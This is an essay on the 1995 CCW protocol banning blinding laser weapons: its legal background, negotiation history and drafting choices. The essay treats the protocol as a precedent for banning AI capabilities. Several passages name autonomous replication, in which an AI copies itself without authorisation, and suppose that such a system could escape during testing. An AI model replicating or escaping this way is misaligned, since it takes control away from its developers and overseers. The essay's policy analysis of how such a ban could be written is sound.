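# The 1995 Ban on Blinding Laser Weapons as a Precedent for Banning Defined AI Capabilities

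## Preventive weapons bans and the treaty behind the laser ban

On 13 October 1995, at a conference in Vienna, states party to the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), or CCW, agreed to prohibit the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban is the convention's fourth protocol, Protocol IV, and has been in force since 30 July 1998. No army had yet fielded such weapons widely, so the protocol is the usual example of a preventive ban, meaning one that states agree on before the prohibited thing is in wide use. Campaigners later held it up as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. More recent proposals would set red lines for artificial intelligence, which are absolute limits on what AI systems may do, be able to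 do or be used for. One candidate is autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human authorisation. Whether states could ban a capability like that as they banned the blinding laser depends on what exactly they would forbid, whether anyone can write a workable rule for it, and how much the wording matters compared with everything else that makes states agree.

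### The rules that cover every weapon

Some rules of the law of war apply to all weapons, including those not yet invented. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and helps develop this law, names two of them in the foreword to its 2005 edition of the convention. Armies must distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and they may not use weapons that inflict excessive injury or suffering on combatants or make their death inevitable.

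The prohibition on excessive injury, also called the rule against unnecessary suffering, protects soldiers. An army may wound and kill enemy soldiers, but not with a weapon that injures them more than its military purpose requires. States applied this reasoning to exploding bullets in 1868 and to expanding bullets in 1899, because an ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action and the extra damage brings no military advantage. The comparison is harder for a new weapon because injury and military advantage have no common scale. Louise Doswald-Beck, then deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, encountered this difficulty with lasers. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), she recalls that many officials readily accepted limits on harm to civilians but had difficulty with the idea of limits on the damage done to soldiers during fighting. Sceptics asked whether it was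 not better to blind a man than to kill him. At an ICRC meeting in April 1991, experts disagreed on whether the existing rule already outlawed blinding by laser, but the vast majority wanted a specific treaty rule either way.

The rule against indiscriminate weapons follows from the duty to distinguish. Under the CCW's protocol on landmines, placing a mine is indiscriminate if it is not directed against a military objective, if the method of delivery cannot be directed at a specific one, or if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers call that last comparison proportionality. A laser beam goes where the soldier points it, so this rule gave campaigners little help against blinding lasers. It matters much more in the case against autonomous weapons, where critics doubt that a machine can tell a civilian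 from a fighter.

Sweden, which led the campaign for the laser ban among governments, thought general rules could not settle whether a particular weapon is legal. In a 1994 working paper, cited in Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, it argued that "a general principle does not suffice" when states need a definite conclusion about a new weapon. The case of nuclear weapons supports this view. According to an introductory note in the United Nations (2010) library of international law, they are the only weapons of mass destruction for which the question of legality under general rules arises, since chemical and biological weapons have their own conventions. The International Court of Justice found in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of war, but it could not say whether their use would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake.

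The Martens Clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899, applies where no treaty does. The CCW repeats it in its preamble. Under the clause, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". According to Human Rights Watch, lawyers disagree about its force. Some treat humanity and public conscience as independent legal standards, so that a weapon could be unlawful simply for offending them. Others treat them as guidance for interpreting existing law. The International Court of Justice has called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but public conscience has no settled definition. In the laser case the clause seems to have worked mainly as an argument for writing new law. The European Parliament borrowed its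 language in June 1995 to condemn deliberate blinding, and states adopted the protocol four months later.

### A framework with protocols

States write much of that specific law for conventional weapons through the CCW. Its framework convention contains general provisions, such as how states join and add new rules, and its separate protocols contain the prohibitions. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may accept the others later. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list kept by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, shows that the convention had 127 parties in June 2024, 17 of which had not accepted the laser protocol.

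| Protocol | Adopted | Subject | Parties, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body | 120 |
| II | 1980 | Mines and booby-traps, original version | 96 |
| II, amended | 1996 | Mines and booby-traps, stricter version | 106 |
| III | 1980 | Incendiary weapons | 116 |
| IV | 1995 | Blinding laser weapons | 110 |
| V | 2003 | Unexploded and abandoned munitions | 98 |

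The convention's scope limits how far it could be extended to AI. It applies to armed conflict, including civil wars for states that have accepted a 2001 amendment, but not to riots and other internal disturbances. New protocols must concern "other categories of conventional weapons". An autonomous weapon fits that description, but a company's AI model that can copy itself does not unless somebody makes it into a weapon. A rule against autonomous replication itself would therefore need a different treaty.

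The convention is best known for deciding by consensus, which means that a text passes only if no state objects. The treaty does not use the word "consensus", however. Article 8 provides that new protocols "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote. *Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert 2021) explains that there was no vote because the delegates could not agree on how to vote. Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, adds on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) that states opposed to a strict consensus rule went along in 1980 because little in the text divided them, but they did not consider the matter permanently settled. In 1995, the UN's Office of Legal Affairs similarly advised that the lack of a decision on voting in 1980 had created no rule and that the conference could choose another procedure.

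In practice, CCW members have decided by consensus, which gives each of them a veto. At the 1995 conference, the 44 participating member states adopted the laser protocol by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Final Report of the Review Conference*. They could not agree on landmines, the main reason they had met, and had to continue negotiating the following year. Governments that wanted complete bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions eventually negotiated them outside the CCW, in treaties of 1997 and 2008.

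The veto also applies to decisions other than the final vote on a treaty. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reported that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the members' annual meeting only if the others restricted observers' participation, and the meeting went ahead informally. The expert group on autonomous weapons needed consensus even to adopt its own report. In November 2026, a month after 163 states had called at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on autonomous weapons, the CCW's members agreed only to two more years of work towards an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the instrument's legal status is still open.

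The case for consensus is reasonable. Rosert, who wants two-thirds majority voting instead, concedes that states are more likely to comply with rules they have all accepted, and that talking in one forum can gradually change opponents' minds. But consensus produces weaker texts. A 2011 draft protocol on cluster munitions could have brought in major producers and users, but it would largely have prohibited only munitions made before 1980, and states never adopted it. If the 1995 legal opinion is right, a majority of members could probably change the procedure. They have not done so, perhaps because a treaty that the main military powers had voted against would bind few of the armies it was meant for.

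### Use, transfer, production, stockpiling, development

Banning a weapon can mean several things. A ban on use forbids firing it, and a ban on transfer forbids selling it or giving it away. Bans on production and stockpiling forbid making and storing it. A ban on development forbids the laboratory work that comes before a finished weapon.

States widened their bans on chemical and biological weapons in stages. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed their use, and the conventions of 1972 and 1993 then prohibited developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring them. Protocol IV bans only use and transfer, so a state that belongs to it can still stockpile blinding lasers. Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, regarded the two bans as an important achievement because the law of armed conflict had never before prohibited both the use and the transfer of a specific weapon, but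 he pointed out that production remained legal.

Whether a ban covers only use or also development and production affects how violations could be detected. Use of a weapon leaves victims, but development and production happen out of public view, and checking on them takes inspectors or very good intelligence. With AI, the choice also affects whether the ban would come in time. A blinding laser in a laboratory is dangerous mostly to the people in the room, but an AI system able to copy itself could conceivably escape while its developers were still testing it, before a ban on use alone would apply.

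### Four ways to write a prohibition

Whatever stage a ban covers, its drafters have to identify what it forbids. They can do this in four main ways, and the CCW's protocols contain versions of all four.

A purpose test bans a thing based on what its maker designed it to do. American copyright law, for example, prohibits selling devices primarily designed to break copy protection. Protocol IV applies this test to lasers. The test keeps useful things that resemble the banned one legal, but a maker can claim some other purpose, which outsiders may find hard to disprove.

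A conduct rule forbids an act whatever device is used, as the law of murder does. The ICRC wanted such a rule for lasers and proposed "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". According to Doswald-Beck, several countries would accept a ban on blinding with lasers but were uncomfortable with a ban that did not specify the type of weapon. A conduct rule also covers devices invented later, which may be why it makes governments nervous. However, it can be enforced only after someone breaks it.

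A capability test forbids a system because it can do something, whether or not anyone designed it for that or uses it that way. In American law, a gun that fires several shots at one pull of the trigger is a machine gun, even if its owner only fires single shots. Protocol I comes close to this, since it covers any weapon whose "primary effect" is to injure by undetectable fragments, whatever its designer intended. Such a test for lasers would have been unacceptable to armies, because the range-finders they rely on can also blind people.

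A proxy threshold limits something easy to measure in place of a danger that is hard to measure. Drink-driving laws limit blood alcohol because police can measure it at the roadside and cannot measure impaired judgement. Under the landmine protocol, mines that a land-based system delivers from less than 500 metres away do not count as "remotely delivered" and are exempt from some restrictions, even though the same mines would be covered if delivered from farther away. A threshold always catches some harmless cases and misses some dangerous ones, and it needs revision when technology changes how the number relates to the danger.

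Drafters can also combine these methods. The landmine protocol prohibits any mine "designed or of a nature to cause" unnecessary suffering, so it bans a mine for either its purpose or its effects.

### Why one AI model has many uses

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Developers train it rather than write out instructions for each task. They feed a very large body of text, computer code and other material through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training program repeatedly changes the weights until the network is good at predicting what comes next. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and complete tasks. The finished model is essentially a large file of numbers, with no part set aside for law or chemistry. The same model can draft a contract, translate a letter and find a fault in a program. If its developers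 connect it to a computer, it can also carry out long tasks by issuing commands.

Autonomous replication would also take many of the skills a model needs to run a company's servers, such as copying files, starting programs on new machines and repairing what breaks. A model's developers may not have wanted it to be able to replicate, or even know that it can, because they learn what a model can do largely by testing it after training.

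A purpose test suits AI poorly because a developer can truthfully say it designed the model to be useful at almost everything. A capability test fits better in principle, but it depends on evaluations that are better at proving a skill present than absent, since a model that fails today may succeed next month with clearer instructions or better tools. A conduct rule has to apply to a person or company, because states cannot hold the model itself responsible. The usual proxy threshold is the amount of computing power used in training, which is measurable but reflects how much went into making a model rather than what the model can do.

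## How blinding lasers came to be banned, 1973–1995

Sweden spent about twenty years trying to interest other governments in a ban on blinding lasers. When governments negotiated one in Vienna, they settled the text in four half-day sessions. This was possible in large part because, in 1995, two such weapons came close to being sold and the United States dropped its opposition to a treaty.

### What a laser does to the eye

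A laser emits a narrow beam of nearly parallel light. The eye's cornea and lens focus the beam onto a tiny point on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back, much as a magnifying glass focuses sunlight. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), this makes the light at least 100,000 times as intense. The eye focuses light this way at wavelengths of roughly 400 to 1,400 nanometres, which cover visible light and the nearest part of the infrared. Infrared light is invisible, so an infrared beam can damage the eye without warning.

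The laser light burns the retina where it lands. A very short pulse also causes a small shockwave that bursts blood vessels, and blood collects under the retina or leaks into the clear gel in front of it. A burn near the edge of the retina normally does little harm to vision, but bleeding from it can spread to the centre, which people need for driving or aiming a rifle. Doctors could not reverse the damage.

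Because the eye concentrates the beam, the weapon needs very little energy. A laser rangefinder, which soldiers use to measure the distance to a target, might emit a pulse of ten millijoules, about the energy needed to lift a paperclip one metre. The pulse lasts about 14 billionths of a second, so its power reaches roughly 700 kilowatts. A portable battery can supply thousands of pulses. A European Parliament committee estimated that a portable weapon's beam would spread to at least half a metre wide at one kilometre, so the soldier would not have to aim exactly at the pupil. Binoculars and telescopic sights make the injury worse because they direct more light into the eye.

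Protecting eyes from laser weapons was hardly practical. Goggles can block a wavelength known in advance, but a weapon can emit several wavelengths or switch between them. A shutter would have to close within trillionths of a second to work.

An unprotected person had to be at least 10 kilometres away to stand safely in the beam of one common type of rangefinder. For someone looking through powerful optics, American safety rules raised a 10-kilometre limit to 80 kilometres. Human Rights Watch, which wanted to ban the weapons and keep the rangefinders, conceded that it could not yet distinguish the two by their technical characteristics. Everyone who drafted later versions of the ban had to deal with this problem.

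### Sweden's early proposals

Sweden made its first proposal in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). Government experts then discussed anti-personnel lasers at two conferences convened by the ICRC, in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976. They had little information, and some thought such weapons unlikely in the near future. But American companies began developing laser weapons for attack helicopters under military contracts in 1975 and 1976, according to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996). States adopted the CCW in 1980 without a protocol on lasers.

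In 1986 Sweden tried again, this time with Switzerland, at the International Conference of the Red Cross, where governments meet the Red Cross organisations every few years. Their draft resolution noted that armies could use lasers to blind people permanently and that such use "may be considered already prohibited under existing international law". A few states with an interest in the weapons objected. According to Doswald-Beck, the others barely discussed it because the vast majority did not know about the research and thought blinding lasers were science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons.

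Sweden also raised the matter at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference. In its 1987 statement, it asked for a ban on lasers designed specifically for use against people, but accepted that lasers aimed at equipment would remain lawful even if they had secondary effects on people. States accepted this compromise eight years later.

The two superpowers took the technology more seriously. In 1987 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, warned that the Soviet Union could deploy low-power lasers against soldiers, and an unnamed official called the effect on morale "horrendous". In September 1988 the US Army's lawyers concluded that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser would be lawful in war. In June 1989 the two countries agreed not to use lasers in peacetime in ways that might injure each other's forces. The American government evidently saw such weapons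 as a serious threat but wanted to keep the right to use them.

### The ICRC's expert meetings

After the 1986 conference, ICRC staff searched the military press for signs that anyone was developing blinding laser weapons and found several. The organisation then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991.

The first meeting, in June 1989, brought together laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers. The ICRC wanted to know whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons on any scale, whether they would blind in most cases and whether the law already forbade that. The experts agreed the problem was serious enough to need more study, and a smaller group of laser and eye specialists reviewed the technical and medical evidence in mid-1990. Peters lists two findings from the meetings and later discussions that were important in the negotiations. The energy and wavelength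 needed to destroy an optical sensor are similar to those that damage an eye, and it would be nearly impossible to build a laser weapon guaranteed only to dazzle. When governments later defended their lasers as anti-sensor devices or dazzlers, the ICRC already had evidence against both descriptions.

The third meeting, in November 1990, took up the sceptics' argument that it is better to be blinded than killed. Surgeons, doctors and psychiatrists with experience of war injuries compared blindness with other battle injuries. Most people hit in battle survive, and even rifles kill only about a quarter of those they hit. Studies of particular wars had found that about one casualty in ten was permanently incapacitated and that 60 percent recovered completely. So for most soldiers the alternative to being blinded was a wound that would heal. The psychiatrists added that blindness is unlike other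 lasting injuries because people rely on sight to organise what their other senses tell them.

Human Rights Watch also replied that armies would probably follow the laser with bullets, because a soldier firing a laser cannot easily see whether it has disabled the target, and a blinded enemy is easy to shoot. The result might be as many deaths as before, plus a large number of blind survivors.

The US Army's lawyers disagreed. Their 1988 opinion held that laser injuries were "more humane" than those from comparable weapons, that wounds lasting beyond the end of a war were common, and that the law did not oblige anyone to design weapons that avoided them. In a 1994 review they added that soldiers would face lasers only at ranges where lawful weapons could also kill them. They had a point about lasting wounds, since artillery shells are legal and can take off a soldier's leg. The claim about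 humaneness is weaker because it depends on soldiers firing the laser instead of a rifle, not before it. As late as July 1995, the Army acknowledged that it had not developed specific tactics for using laser weapons.

The last meeting, in April 1991, produced the call for a specific treaty rule, which most participants thought should be a protocol to the CCW. The 37 government officials, from 22 countries, attended in a personal capacity, so their advice committed no government. The ICRC drafted a resolution condemning "blinding as a method of warfare" for the next Red Cross conference, due in Budapest that winter. The conference did not take place as planned, and nobody negotiated the text. In early soundings, a few governments had objected, and many others had seen no urgency and, on principle, disliked adding to the law of war.

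### A place on the agenda

France's request in February 1993 for a conference to review the CCW created an opportunity to ban blinding lasers. Any party could demand such a conference once ten years had passed without one. Governments wanted the conference to tighten the rules on landmines, and most were reluctant to take on a second subject. Sweden pressed hard to leave room for one, and obtained a clause in the letter that 29 states sent to the UN in December 1993. The letter did not mention lasers, but the clause allowed the preparatory group to consider proposals on "existing or future Protocols" once it had made significant progress on mines.

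The group first discussed possible new protocols at its third meeting, in August 1994. Sweden and the ICRC each submitted a text, and twelve of the thirteen states that spoke approved of banning the use of lasers to blind. Many of them insisted that the wording must protect rangefinders and target designators, which mark a target with a laser spot so that a bomb or missile can home in on it. The group had planned only three meetings, but it added a fourth, in January 1995, because the work on landmines was going slowly. Delegates did not negotiate a text on lasers until then. Without that delay, the laser proposal might have reached Vienna as little more than two rival drafts.

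Meanwhile the ICRC had been looking for allies. In September 1994 it published an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a photograph of gassed First World War soldiers on the cover. It also published a separate sheet answering sceptics' questions. National Red Cross societies lobbied their own governments, and the World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and war veterans' organisations endorsed a ban.

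By the January meeting, 25 states supported a protocol. France and Britain accepted the aim but worried that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might be accused of war crimes. Only the United States opposed having a protocol at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the problems a ban would cause for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. The chairman sent a draft to the Vienna conference anyway, with a note that it committed nobody. Since the conference was likely to require consensus, American opposition could still have blocked the protocol.

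### The two weapons of 1995

That spring, visitors to an arms fair in the Philippines could inspect the ZM-87 Portable Laser Disturber, a laser weapon made by the Chinese arms company Norinco. It stood on a tripod and weighed about 33 kilograms. According to Norinco's specifications, it fired fifteen-megawatt pulses at two wavelengths at once, and could injure eyes at two to three kilometres, or almost five if the person was looking through a sight with sevenfold magnification. It could dazzle people at up to ten kilometres. Each battery lasted for more than 10,000 pulses. The sales leaflet listed "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers among the weapon's main uses.

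The American weapon was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which Lockheed Sanders developed for the Army. It was mounted on an M16 rifle, weighed 19 kilograms and could burn a retina at about 900 metres. The Army planned to buy around 2,500 of them at $85,000 to $100,000 each. Officially, its targets were optical and electronic devices. Army lawyers wrote in 1994 that disrupting such devices was its "primary effect" and that its effect on people was "ancillary". The beam overloads electronic sensors, but it passes through a glass lens without damaging the lens and enters the eye behind it. Against a soldier using binoculars or an ordinary telescopic sight, the weapon could therefore work only by injuring the soldier's eyes.

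| | ZM-87 | LCMS |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Norinco, China | Lockheed Sanders, United States |
| Form | On a tripod | On an M16 rifle |
| Weight | About 33 kg | About 19 kg |
| Stated range for eye injury | 2–3 km | About 900 m |
| Stated purpose | Injuring or dazzling eyes; damaging sensors | Finding and disrupting optical devices |

Both weapons were clumsy. The news at first discouraged the ICRC's campaigners, but Doswald-Beck thinks it helped them. Many ministries had still believed that blinding lasers were far off or would never come, and now a company was advertising one. The ZM-87 also showed that the technology would spread beyond a few rich armies. Pentagon counter-terrorism officials believed that Norinco was aiming to sell it to "rogue states". American troops would be at risk too. The Marine Corps had warned that anyone who looked through binoculars or a rangefinder at an enemy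 with such lasers risked permanent blindness.

### The American reversal

Three members of Congress asked President Clinton to support a ban. In February 1995 he told them that negotiating on lasers would draw attention away from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing because all three were leading campaigners against landmines.

In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons*, which described ten American laser weapon programmes, many of them unknown to the public. It drew on the Army's 1994 legal review of the LCMS, which the organisation had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The report came out shortly before the Army hoped to get a decision, in June, to start full-scale production. According to Doswald-Beck, the report and the press coverage prompted the Pentagon to review both its laser programmes and its opposition to a protocol. On 31 July, at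 the urging of Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans, about 50 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. Human Rights Watch counts 48 signatories and Arkin counts 51.

Perry announced the new policy on 1 September, just over three weeks before the Vienna conference. The Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations to ban them. Unenhanced vision means sight with the naked eye or with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. The day before the announcement, the Army had signed a $16.8 million contract for fifty LCMS weapons and 25 low-power versions for training.

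Human Rights Watch concluded that the Pentagon had worded its policy to keep every existing programme, and the contract made that look plausible. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) quotes a campaigner in Vienna who thought the same: "Their idea is to have their present programmes sanctioned". But on 5 October, with the talks still under way, the Pentagon went further than the policy's wording required and ordered the Army to end the LCMS programme, saying that it did not fit the new policy.

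The Pentagon gave way because the armed forces had little to lose. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on tactical laser weapons without fully fielding one. Lasers need a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken them, and other new weapons could already destroy tanks from far away. Perry also found little support among senior officers for blinding as a way of fighting. When the Marines took experimental lasers to Somalia in early 1995, their commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, forbade his troops to dazzle people with them. Jan Lodal, a deputy undersecretary of defence, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

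The campaign probably mattered most for the timing. The weapons had been of doubtful use for years, but only the report and the letters forced a decision on the LCMS before Vienna. Most of the detailed accounts come from participants, who had good access to the facts but also some reason to credit the campaign. Peters wrote Human Rights Watch's September report and attended the conference for the organisation, Arkin was its consultant, and Doswald-Beck negotiated for the ICRC. Lodal's explanation from inside the Pentagon, which gives both the discomfort and the lack of need as reasons, fits their accounts fairly well. It does not show that discomfort alone would have stopped a weapon the Army badly wanted.

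### Four sessions in Vienna

When the conference opened on 25 September, 37 states were on record in favour of a ban. China's position was unclear, since it had said little beyond asking the conference to concentrate on landmines. At the first session on lasers, on 26 September, its delegate said China was ready to negotiate, which removed the other obvious threat of a veto.

The committee's chairman, Ambassador Wolfgang Hoffmann of Germany, wanted to finish the laser talks quickly because landmines were the main business, so he set aside four half-days for them. The second session, on 29 September, ended without agreement on the main dispute, which was whether to prohibit blinding itself or only a particular kind of weapon. The United States and Britain feared that the broader rule would expose their soldiers to prosecution. Germany replied that governments ought to worry more about soldiers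 becoming victims of these weapons.

On 3 October a working group led by a Bulgarian delegate produced a text. Sweden thought it too vague and asked for further informal talks that evening, where a small group of the states most concerned worked out a compromise. They presented it as the only possible wording. At the last session, on 5 October, nobody contested it, but fifteen states said they had wanted something stricter.

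Both the disputes and a shortage of time shaped the treaty. Ten states asked for a ban on production and four objected, partly because it would require inspections that there was no time to negotiate. Austria proposed that parties consult each other about compliance, and India strongly supported the idea, but it was dropped, mainly for lack of time. Austria did secure a ban on transfer, arguing that without one a party might pass the weapons to a state outside the treaty. Sceptical delegations had to ask their capitals for new instructions, and it was uncertain until the last session whether the transfer ban would survive. The conference formally adopted the protocol on 13 October.

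Reaching agreement quickly also had advantages. The Pentagon had adopted its position only weeks before the talks began, and no army's tactics or industry's profits yet depended on these weapons. Supporters of a broader ban could have held out for better wording, but each further round would have given opponents time to regroup.

### Had anyone used them already?

The evidence from before 1995 leaves it unclear whether blinding lasers were used before they were banned, though campaigners for other bans often say they were not. Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014), a memorandum urging governments to ban autonomous weapons in the same way, claims that blinding lasers "have not been used in any conflict situation".

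In the early 1980s, Britain fitted some warships with the Laser Dazzle Sight, which reportedly disturbed the vision of pilots attacking a ship during the Falklands War of 1982. A British minister later described it as a rudimentary system meant to dazzle pilots into breaking off their attacks, and said that the equipment no longer existed. Doswald-Beck nevertheless calls it the only blinding laser that had been deployed. These descriptions can both be right, because any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. Two laser experts quoted by Human Rights Watch thought it almost impossible to dazzle someone in daylight without causing permanent damage. None of these accounts, however, reports a pilot who permanently lost his sight. The rule that states adopted in 1995 would not have covered the device, because its purpose was to dazzle.

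The American soldier's injury in the Gulf War was closer to a blinding. In 1991 he was looking through a hand-held rangefinder at an Iraqi bunker when he saw a red flash and immediately lost the sight of his left eye. Ratnasabapathy reported from Vienna that the ICRC called him one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. Doctors found damage consistent with laser burns, but this cannot establish what kind of device caused it or whether the Iraqis meant to blind him. Early rangefinders used ruby lasers, which emit red light, and a German teenager suffered similar injuries from a red flash when he watched an American tank on manoeuvres. An Iraqi soldier measuring the distance to the American position could have injured the soldier by accident in the same way.

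Most other reports are hard to assess. An American military intelligence centre thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, probably through tank rangefinders that crews may have aimed at enemy troops deliberately. It had no confirmation that Iraq had fielded purpose-built laser weapons. American aircrews reported four laser incidents involving Soviet ships in late 1989, after the two countries had agreed to avoid such incidents, and one crew member suffered an eye injury. The Defense Intelligence Agency said that a laser had impaired a co-pilot's vision for ten minutes in 1987, but two experts doubted this, partly because nobody else aboard noticed a bright light.

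Soldiers had therefore very probably suffered laser injuries before 1995, and some armies may have aimed lasers at eyes on purpose. Nobody has documented the use in war of a weapon built to blind people permanently. Peters makes the more careful claim that states banned the weapon before it was widely deployed, and the evidence supports her. It also suggests that a laser that blinded someone in 1995 would most likely have been an ordinary rangefinder, which every version of the ban was meant to allow.

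## What the protocol's wording forbids and permits

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) has four articles and fewer than 200 words. The negotiators in Vienna worked from a three-article draft that the chairman of the preparatory meetings had proposed in January 1995. They tightened its rule against a kind of weapon but replaced its rule against blinding people with a much weaker provision.

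| Final article | January 1995 draft | Text adopted in October 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No use of laser weapons "primarily designed" to blind; a ban on production in brackets, meaning not yet agreed | No use or transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind permanently, even as one function among several |
| 2 | No use of laser beams against people's eyesight "as a method of warfare" | States must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid blinding people permanently |
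| 3 | Exemption for blinding as a side effect of legitimate laser use | The same exemption, "including laser systems used against optical equipment" |
| 4 | No definition | A definition of permanent blindness, with a threshold of 20/200 |

### Banning an act or banning a weapon

The first two drafts, from August 1994, regulated conduct. Sweden's draft would have prohibited using laser beams against people with the "intention or expected result" of seriously damaging their eyesight. The ICRC's would have prohibited blinding as a method of warfare, and any use of laser weapons against people's eyesight. According to Doswald-Beck, the ICRC left out intention and foreseeability to make the rule more explicit. An army that set out to blind enemy infantry with its ordinary laser rangefinders would have violated both.

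The January draft combined a conduct rule of this kind with a separate ban on weapons designed to blind. Most delegations were reasonably happy with this arrangement, since the conduct rule covered the misuse of lawful equipment and the ban covered the weapon itself. Negotiators in Vienna kept the ban as Article 1. The conduct rule caused more difficulty than anything else in the text and became the duty of precaution in Article 2.

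### "Specifically designed"

The words "specifically designed" came from a policy the Pentagon announced in September 1995, and the American delegation brought them to Vienna in a working paper. The United States said several times that the words covered a weapon with more than one function if one of those was to blind people, but France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively". Britain preferred "primarily", the word in the January draft.

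The choice would have decided the status of the Chinese ZM-87, which its maker advertised both for injuring eyes and for damaging sensors. The French reading would have made it legal because it could also be used against sensors. Under the British reading, lawyers would have had to argue about which use was the main one, and the US Army's lawyers had already called the effect of their own LCMS on people "ancillary". The American reading plainly covered the ZM-87.

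The ICRC's delegate objected to basing a prohibition on a word that was ambiguous and would be hard to translate, and urged the conference to write the American meaning into the article. After consulting their capitals, delegations agreed to add "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

This settled how many purposes a banned weapon may have, but not how an outsider can determine its purpose. Sales literature, power settings and training manuals are all evidence, and the maker controls most of it. The legal scholars Carnahan and Robertson predicted in 1996 that advertising like the Chinese company's "can be expected to cease" now that a standard existed. The *Commentary on Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1998) calls this prediction even more disturbing than the advertisement, presumably because a maker could drop the claim from its advertising and still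 produce the weapon.

The word "weapon" limits the article too. Only Austria proposed a definition, and the conference did not adopt one. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *An Amendment and Three Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (2008), which recommended that the United States join the protocol, breaks Article 1 into four conditions. The laser must be a weapon, and its makers must have specifically designed it to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. If any condition is not met, the ban does not apply. The committee explains that almost any laser can injure an eye under the right circumstances, so the negotiators banned only a narrow class, to protect soldiers who use other lasers from liability.

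### Binoculars, glasses and the naked eye

"Unenhanced vision" was also an American phrase. Many delegations found it unclear, so Article 1 defines it as the naked eye or the eye with "corrective eyesight devices", meaning glasses or contact lenses. A soldier looking through binoculars or a telescopic sight therefore has enhanced vision, and a weapon designed to blind only people using magnifying optics like these falls outside the article. The American delegation said it wanted the phrase so that the ban would not cover systems used against optics.

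Such a weapon is physically possible, because a weak laser could be harmless to the naked eye at normal fighting distances and still blind anyone using field glasses. *Blinded by the Light* (McCall, 1997) cites a 1990 newspaper report that Britain had developed a tank-mounted laser to blind soldiers permanently through their gunsights and periscopes. The British government told Parliament in January 1995 that it had no plans to develop a laser weapon designed to blind people permanently. If anyone did build the reported device, its designers could argue that Article 1 does not cover it.

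### Why nobody described the weapon technically

No delegation suggested defining the weapon by its wavelength, energy or range. The ICRC thought a technical description would be extremely difficult to write and would delay the protocol considerably.

The ban was hard to word because laser weapons and ordinary military lasers overlap in wavelength and power. Peters, who attended for Human Rights Watch, notes that many rangefinders and target designators operate at 1,064 nanometres, including the rangefinder on the American M1 tank. The Dazer, an American laser weapon, operated at 755 nanometres. Both wavelengths reach the retina, so a ban on all wavelengths that do so would have outlawed the rangefinders along with the weapons. If the ban had covered only the wavelengths of known weapons, makers could have chosen others. Power does not separate the two groups either, because Class IV, the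 highest of the usual laser safety classes, contains rangefinders and surgical lasers as well as the LCMS and the Dazer.

States could have chosen a proxy threshold anyway and required every battlefield laser to operate outside the retinal band. McCall reports that Canada, Norway and the United States were already developing "eye-safe" rangefinders of this sort. But armies would have had to replace a lot of equipment. McCall also cites studies suggesting that the Soviet army had adapted some 50,000 lasers on vehicles and guns for blinding troops. And a powerful laser operating outside the band can still injure the cornea painfully. The negotiators avoided these problems by using the purpose test.

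### Production and transfer

The proposed ban on production failed mainly because it would have needed verification, which the chairman thought would have to be intrusive. The purpose test made verification harder, because an inspector in a laser factory could not have told a weapon from a rangefinder by its wavelength or power. The inspector would have needed the design documents and perhaps the army's plans for using the laser.

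The argument was not conclusive, however, because the 1972 convention on biological weapons bans production without a system of inspections. States could likewise have banned production of blinding lasers, which would have made open production illegal even if some violations went unnoticed. The supporters instead got a reference in the committee's report to taking the matter up at a later conference, and a final declaration that recognised "the need for achieving the total prohibition" of the weapons. In a letter of May 1996, Perry acknowledged that the protocol does not prohibit research, development or production, but added that his department did not intend to spend money on weapons it could not use.

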